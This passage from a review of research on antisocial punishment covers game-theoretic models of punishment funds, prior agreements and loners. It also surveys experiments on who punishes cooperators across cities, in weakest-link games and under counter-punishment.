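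Either fund can therefore persist once nearly everyone supports it, in line with Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Salahshour finds three stable outcomes when r is below n: plain defection, antisocial punishment and prosocial punishment. Which one a population reaches depends on its starting mix of strategies. The outcomes below are for populations in which all four strategies start out equally common.

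| Punishment factor ρ | Public goods factor r | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below about 9 | plain defectors |
| Low | Above about 9 | plain cooperators |
| High | Low | antisocial defectors |
| High | High enough, but it can be below 9 | punishing cooperators |

Neither fund evolves if it spends almost everything on one kind of target, so each must punish both its opponents and its own second-order free riders. Antisocial defectors win if γ, the amount a player gives up to support a fund, is very small, and nobody supports either fund if γ is very large. Punishing cooperators do best when γ is close to c. Szolnoki and Perc had found a similar pattern on their lattice, where antisocial defectors were also favoured when punishers gave up very little to punish.

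### Why punishing cooperators can win in a mixed population

Punishing cooperators can win here even when r is below n, which is surprising because the two funds fine equally hard and contributing still lowers a player's own payoff. The reason seems to be how the model turns payoffs into offspring. Each player belongs to one random group per generation and reproduces in proportion to the exponential of what she earns there, so one very good result counts for more than several average ones.

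Suppose half the population are punishing cooperators and half are antisocial defectors, with r = 5 and the other values as before. By Salahshour's formulas, the cooperators earn 0.44 less on average than the defectors but leave about 2.6 times as many offspring. This is because some cooperators happen to be in groups made up mostly of punishing cooperators, where they receive large contributions and small fines. A defector in such a group would receive large fines. At r = 1.5, being in such a group is worth less, and the defectors leave about 1.5 times as many offspring as the cooperators.

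Salahshour concludes that punishment can promote cooperation without any other mechanism. But the result in this example depends heavily on chance differences between groups, as it did in the group model of Powers and colleagues. García and Traulsen average each strategy's payoff over all possible groups before calculating reproduction. If Salahshour's model did the same, antisocial defectors would win this contest when the strategies start with equal shares.

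Local interaction made punishment harder to establish but more likely to be prosocial. On a lattice where everyone had eight neighbours and took part in nine overlapping groups, cooperators who punished overcame antisocial defectors at much lower values of r, but both kinds of punishment fund usually needed a larger ρ to evolve.

In one simulation, with r = 4 and ρ = 3.47, antisocial defectors spread first. Small blocks of punishing cooperators then formed and drove out nearly all the defectors. Finally, plain cooperators slowly replaced these punishers, and a few defectors survived in narrow bands among them. Punishing cooperators can therefore help cooperation spread even where they don't last.

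In another version, a fund with nobody to punish divides its money among the people who paid into it. Both kinds of punishment then evolve more easily, even if the funds never fine second-order free riders. This assumption is generous because the refund is multiplied by ρ, which represents how much harm a payment can do to its targets and need not apply to refunds. With ρ = 5, each of nine punishing cooperators pays in 1 and gets back 5, and so would each of nine antisocial defectors whose fund has no cooperators to punish.

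### Agreements made before the game

Han (2016), in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, returns to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the game, a proposer can offer her partner an agreement that both will cooperate, and she pays an arrangement cost to make it binding. If the partner refuses, they don't play and both earn 0. A partner who accepts and then defects must compensate the proposer. Nobody else can be punished under an agreement. If neither player proposes one, they may punish each other as usual.

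The model has seven strategies. Four are familiar: plain cooperators, punishing cooperators, plain defectors and antisocial defectors. The fifth is the proposer. The other two accept an agreement if a partner offers one, but only one of them keeps it. Without an agreement, both defect and punish cooperators.

In Han's main example, b = 4, c = 1, γ = 1, β = 3, the arrangement cost is 1 and the compensation is 3. Two proposers who meet share the arrangement cost.

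| Player | Partner | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing cooperator | Antisocial defector | −5 | 0 |
| Proposer | Antisocial defector | 0 | 0 |
| Proposer | Agreement breaker | 1 | 1 |
| Proposer | Proposer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Proposer | Punishing cooperator | 2 | 3 |
| Punishing cooperator | Punishing cooperator | 3 | 3 |

A punishing cooperator does badly among antisocial defectors, but a proposer loses nothing, because the defectors refuse her agreement and no game takes place. Once there are two proposers, they can earn a payoff of 2.5 from each other, so they spread. Punishing cooperators then replace the proposers by accepting their agreements without giving up any payoff to arrange them. The population stays cooperative until plain cooperators drift in and defectors follow.

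Han calculated the results in the low-mutation limit for a population of 100, first for the main example and then for 10,000 random sets of values.

| What players can use | Cooperators in the main example | Average over random sets | Random sets with more than half cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment only | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Agreements only | 63% | 41% | 45% |
| Both | 81% | 65% | 75% |

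When both strategies were available, punishing cooperators made up 66% of the population in the main example and proposers only 12%. Agreements let cooperation begin among antisocial defectors, but proposers then gave way to punishing cooperators, who could maintain cooperation without the cost of arranging agreements.

Players need no information about a partner's past, which Han considers an advantage over models based on reputation. But they need a way to enforce penalties for breaking agreements. Han suggests that contracts, pledges, emotions or reputation could do this. Contracts usually depend on courts, whose origin would also need explaining, and reputation would require the information about past behavior that the model was meant to do without.

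The result also depends on antisocial defectors being unable to punish someone whose agreement they turn down. If they could, the proposer would lose 3 and the defector only 1, and proposers could no longer spread from small numbers. Refusal therefore gives proposers much the same protection that loners had in García and Traulsen's 2012 model.

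## Do people punish in the way the models predict?

People do punish cooperators, in some cities about as often as they punish free riders. The evidence on who punishes them fits the models less well. In Rand and Nowak's optional game, most punishment of cooperators comes from loners, but the two research teams that tested this experimentally got opposite results.

### The same game in sixteen cities

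Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute, and every contributed token gave each of the four players 0.4 tokens (so r = 1.6). A player who contributed all 20 tokens ended the round with 12 fewer tokens than if she had kept them.

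In one version, nobody could punish. In the second, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3 (γ = 1 and β = 3), and players did not learn who had punished them. The table lists nine of the cities in order of increasing antisocial punishment.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
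|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, students in the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, including Muscat and Minsk, contributed about as much as students in the other eight, averaging 8.5 tokens compared with 8.7. With punishment, they contributed much less than the others, averaging 10.0 tokens compared with 15.8. Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no clear difference in the other five.

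The cities differed much less in how they treated low contributors. In Boston, students spent 2.74 tokens on average to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. At that rate, a player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything would lose about 25 tokens to punishment, roughly twice the 12 she saved by not contributing.

These results resemble the contrast between the restricted and the full strategy sets, since punishment supported cooperation only where people rarely punished contributors. The two kinds of punishment cancel out in Hauser and colleagues' calculations, but they did not in these experiments. Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups, controlling for city and first-round contributions. Each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with later contributions that were 1.3 tokens lower, and each extra point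 of prosocial punishment with contributions only 0.5 tokens higher. Part of this gap may arise because low contributors do more antisocial punishing, so falling contributions also lead to more antisocial punishment.

Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Their definition is broader than the one in the models. It includes a player who contributes nothing and fines another non-contributor. Armao would call her a selfish punisher, and in some models such players help cooperators.

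### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures to explain the differences between cities. The first is based on survey answers about whether it is ever justifiable to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly or dodge fares on public transport. The second is an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police and the likelihood of crime. Students from countries with stricter civic attitudes punished low contributors more and other contributors less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also engaged in less antisocial punishment, but showed no clear difference in prosocial punishment.

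National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, because six of the countries with the least of it rank high on political rights and press freedom. The article argues that this is too simple, because China ranks low on such measures but the students in Chengdu punished few contributors.

Rand and Nowak offer an explanation based on their model, in which a more productive public good (a higher r) brings more cooperation and less antisocial punishment. Weak law and corruption make public projects less productive, so people in such countries may have learned to expect little from contributing. But all 16 groups of students played with the same r, so this explanation works only if the students brought habits from daily life into the laboratory. The correlation also fits the models in which visible institutions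 protect cooperation. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover only 16 cities and many national traits vary together.

### How much of it is revenge?

A low contributor who has just lost tokens can guess that high contributors were responsible, and may punish them in return without knowing who did it. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment rose with the punishment a player had received in the previous round. The effect was strong in seven cities, weak in two, and not statistically clear in the rest.

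Punishment in the first round cannot be revenge for earlier punishment. Rand and Nowak reanalysed that round and found that in five cities (Muscat, Minsk, Samara, Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk) there was no statistically significant difference between how often students punished low contributors and how often they punished the others. They conclude that the two kinds of punishment were equally common there. This fits Muscat and Minsk, but in the other three cities the difference narrowly missed significance. In Athens, where antisocial punishment over all ten rounds was second only to Muscat's, students clearly punished low contributors more often in the first round, so revenge may explain more of the antisocial punishment in later rounds.

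So antisocial punishment does exist without revenge, as the models assume. Rand and Nowak also expect people to punish cooperators more where cooperators are rare. The comparison of cities fits this prediction, but an experiment does not. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners who mostly cooperated or mostly defected, and they punished cooperators more often when most partners cooperated. They also punished defectors more often then, so they were not simply punishing whoever was in the minority.

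The experiment lasted a single session, whereas the model describes habits that spread over a long time, so both could be right. But the experiment suggests that the rarity of cooperators isn't the only reason people in low-cooperation societies punish them.

### Do loners punish cooperators?

Rand and Nowak predicted from their optional game that many people who contribute little when they have to play would rather not play, and that people who opt out when they can will punish high contributors when they can't. The researchers tested both predictions in 2010 with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small payments for short tasks. Players in groups of four received 40 cents each, and the researchers doubled all contributions and shared them equally among the group. A player could opt out of the first game and take 50 cents instead.

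The first experiment had 124 recruits. Of these, 73 chose whether to join an optional game and then played a compulsory one with new partners. Those who opted out contributed an average of 20.4 cents to the compulsory game, and those who joined contributed 29.4. The other 51 recruits played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much as the 73 did overall, so being offered the choice did not seem to change how people played.

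In the second experiment, 196 recruits made the same choice and then played a compulsory game with punishment. Each decided in advance how to treat a partner who contributed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents. They could leave the partner alone, pay 4 cents to take away 12, or pay 8 cents to take away 24. Recruits who had opted out spent more on punishing full contributors than the others did, even after Rand and Nowak controlled for these recruits' lower contributions.

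This only partly confirms the second prediction. In the model, loners punish cooperators far more often than they punish defectors, because only cooperators can displace loners. The recruits who had opted out punished low contributors as much as everyone else did, so their behaviour looks more like spite than a defence against cooperators in particular. They also had to join the game in which they punished, so the experiment did not test whether people who stay out of a game will punish those who join it.

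Pancotto and colleagues tested this on tablets with 236 people in several Italian towns. The sample was more varied than a student sample but still included many students. Loners again contributed less than others in the compulsory games, but they punished little in any game. The people who punished full contributors were those who contributed 0 or 10 of their 40 tokens.

| | Rand and Nowak | Pancotto and colleagues |
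|---|---|---|
| Setting | online, one session per person | in person, in Italian towns |
| Payment for opting out, compared with an endowment of 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Games with punishment | compulsory only | optional, then compulsory |
| Can loners punish while they abstain? | no | yes |
| Can others punish loners for abstaining? | no | yes |
| Who punished full contributors more? | people who had opted out | low contributors |

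The payment for opting out may explain much of the disagreement. In the models, a loner's payoff σ must exceed what players earn when everyone defects. This was true in the online experiment, where a loner received 50 cents and players in a group of defectors kept 40. A selfish person who expected the other three to contribute less than 20 cents between them did better by opting out. In Italy, a loner received 40 tokens. She could keep the same amount by joining and contributing nothing, and she might also gain from other people's contributions. Selfish players there had little reason to opt out, except perhaps to avoid punishment. Pancotto and colleagues suggest that their loners distrusted others or preferred to avoid them.

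If so, the two experiments studied different kinds of people. Under the Italian rules, some of the online recruits who opted out might have joined and contributed nothing, and would then have counted as low contributors.

The Italian evidence against the prediction is also weaker than it first appears. Only 12 people opted out of the game without punishment, and 38 out of the game with it. In the compulsory game, the best estimate gives loners slightly lower odds than others of punishing a full contributor. But the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 times the others' odds, so loners could have been considerably more likely to do so. The optional game gives stronger evidence that loners punish less. That result matters more for the model, because its loners also punish while abstaining.

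Even the online results do not show that loners did most of the antisocial punishing. In both experiments, people who contributed little were more likely to punish full contributors. Yet defectors in the optional model punish cooperators less often than chance would predict, because cooperators are no threat to them. The model thus gives a reason for antisocial punishment by loners, which is hard to find in people, but little reason for the more common punishment by low contributors.

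### Do people leave loners alone?

García and Traulsen's 2012 model restored cooperation by assuming that loners neither punish nor are punished. In the Italian experiment, loners rarely punished anyone, as the model assumes, but high contributors punished loners about as severely as they punished free riders.

The punishment of loners in Italy is less damaging to cooperation than it might seem, because high contributors spent the most on it. In the version of the model where others can punish loners, cooperation suffers because defectors use fines to stop loners from displacing them. If defectors rarely punish loners, loners could still break up a population of defectors. But the experiment cannot show what would happen in a population made up almost entirely of defectors, which is where loners must be safe from punishment for cooperation to evolve in the model.

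The experiment also provided little evidence that letting people opt out helps cooperation when they can punish. Despite the article's title, contributions were highest when everyone had to take part, at 27.6 tokens. In the optional game with punishment, those who joined contributed 26.4, and the average falls to about 22 if the 38 loners are counted as contributing nothing. The models predict that opting out helps over many generations by letting a population escape from defection, which a session of three or four games cannot test.

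### When the lowest contribution decides

People punish contributors less when everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution in the group. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared two games in Valencia, Spain, a region where earlier studies had found much antisocial punishment. Students played in fixed groups of four, for 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Each student received 50 units per round. In the linear game, the usual public goods game, each unit contributed gave every member 0.5 units. In the weakest-link game, every member received twice the group's lowest contribution.

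Suppose three players contribute all 50 units and the fourth contributes 10.

| | Linear game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the low contributor | 120 | 60 |
| Payoff of each of the others | 80 | 20 |
| Payoff of everyone if the low contributor gives 50 too | 100 | 100 |

The low contributor would lose 20 by matching the others in the linear game but gain 40 in the weakest-link game. The results with punishment also differed greatly between the two games.

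| | Linear game | Weakest-link game |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 53% |
| Public good provided with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| How often players punished those who contributed less | 48% | 34% |
| How often players punished those who contributed more | 33% | 8% |
| Groups that earned more with punishment than without | 4 of 15 | 11 of 14 |

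The difference in antisocial punishment was statistically significant, but the difference in prosocial punishment was not. Punishment raised contributions in the linear game, but the cost of imposing and paying fines left most groups poorer. High contributors in the linear game cut their contributions when others gave less, whereas those in the weakest-link game kept theirs high even though they gained nothing by giving more than the lowest contributor.

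Fatas and Mateu reject the idea that the weakest-link game is simply easier. Without punishment, groups provided 17% of the maximum in its first round, against 50% in the first round of the linear game, and their lead over the linear groups across all 20 rounds was only marginally significant. But in the weakest-link game, a player who expects the others to contribute 50 does best by contributing 50 herself, so the difficulty is to coordinate. In the models of antisocial punishment, a player does best by defecting whatever the others do. The Valencia result therefore shows that antisocial punishment depends on the kind of joint project, even in a place where it is common, but it does not show how punishment could overcome defection in the models' game.

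### When the target can hit back

In these experiments, a player didn't know who had punished her, so she could take revenge only on the group at large. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

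This agrees with Wolff's model of retaliation, in which a defector hits back so that cooperators will leave her alone in later rounds. But *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), an earlier version of the study, reports the same decline among strangers as in groups that stayed together. Among strangers, a player who retaliates has much less to gain from being left alone later. The threat of retaliation still worked, which suggests people expect others to retaliate out of anger or habit even when it isn't profitable.

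Communication may remove much of the danger of counter-punishment. Andrighetto et al. studied a similar game in which players kept fixed identifiers, so everyone could follow what each person did. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, with or without counter-punishment. The option to retaliate did not lower cooperation compared with earlier experiments that lacked it, but this is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varies only that option. Few evolutionary models of punishment let players talk before or between rounds, although Han's model of prior agreements comes close.

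### Do people prefer punishers as partners?

In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, a reputation for punishing brings help, as it did in the 2013 experiment by dos Santos and colleagues. But donors in the model cannot choose whom they meet. When people can choose, someone who has been punished may leave rather than start to cooperate.

*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports an experiment with participants in the United States and Japan in which being punished by a partner made people less likely to choose that partner again. So although a reputation for punishing can deter defection among people who must deal with each other, it can also drive away partners who are free to choose someone else.

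Bystanders may see a punisher differently than her target does. *Why we don't always punish* notes earlier evidence that people trust those who punish wrongdoing on behalf of someone else. It suggests that the preference for such punishers depends on what people want from a partner, because someone looking for generosity may see the same punishment as spite. Hilbe and Traulsen's model leaves no room for these different interpretations, because an informed donor knows exactly what each recipient will punish and considers only whether she will be fined.

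### Can punishing cooperators do some good?

*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment*, a study from Stanford, argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation if conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate unconditionally. Several models make this plausible. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, for example, cooperation collapses after unconditional cooperators replace opportunists, because unconditional cooperators also help people who never punish. Fining unconditional cooperators could prevent them from replacing opportunists.

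Actual antisocial punishment may not work like this. The argument requires punishers who cooperate, but in Italy, people who punished full contributors mostly contributed little themselves. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, groups with more antisocial punishment later contributed less.

The same data give some support to a milder version of the argument. In most of the 16 cities, antisocial punishment was lighter the more the target had contributed. Someone who gives 10 tokens and fines a partner who gave 12 may want both of them to give more, and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some players had this aim. Their definition counts such punishment as antisocial even though it is meant to increase cooperation.

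### Why laboratory behaviour is weak evidence about evolution

An experiment can show that people punish cooperators without showing why that tendency evolved. Herrmann and colleagues list many possible motives besides revenge: a taste for dominance, a wish to earn more than others, resentment of people who make one look bad, suspicion of generosity, and dislike of anyone who behaves unusually. Several of these would produce the same pattern of punishment, and each could have evolved, or been learned, for reasons unrelated to public goods.

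Punishers in laboratory games can also benefit in ways that most of the models leave out. Players in the models usually have fixed strategies, so a fine lowers a defector's payoff without changing what she does next, but real people adjust their behavior. If a deduction point in Herrmann and colleagues' game led its target to contribute 3 more tokens in the next round, the punisher would get back 1.2 tokens for the 1 she spent, and more if the change lasted. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from situations like this, where punishers can expect a net benefit. Prosocial punishment in a repeated game therefore doesn't prove that people evolved to make sacrifices for the group.

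Rand and Nowak respond to such problems by focusing on the first round, before players have learned how the game works. They cite two earlier experiments in which larger fines raised contributions, but only after several rounds. In the first round, the size of the fine made no significant difference. In their view, first-round choices reflect intuitions people formed in everyday life.

This is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that their model of the compulsory game cannot explain how people play compulsory games, because cooperation never prevails in the model. They therefore suggest that people's intuitions come from optional settings, such as starting a business or sharing a flat, though they accept that this is only one possible explanation of their results. If another experiment failed to fit the optional model, someone could suggest yet another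 setting.

The variation between cities is also hard to use as a test of the optional model. In that model, a population moves between cooperation, defection and abstention even if r and the fines never change, so two societies with identical conditions can behave differently for a long time. Almost any mixture of behaviour across 16 cities would therefore be compatible with the model. Rand and Nowak also warn that the cities are not a random sample of the world's cultures.

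Other researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* used a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who can return a fair share or keep most of it. In the first study, participants punished 47% of the partners who cheated them, and in the second, 64%. They trusted partners less when they knew those partners had been willing to cheat other people, but were no more likely to punish them for cheating. The paper presents this as evidence against the theory that punishment evolved to uphold group norms. This argument assumes that an evolved motive would respond to a written summary of a stranger's past as it once did to life in a small group, which the experiment cannot test.
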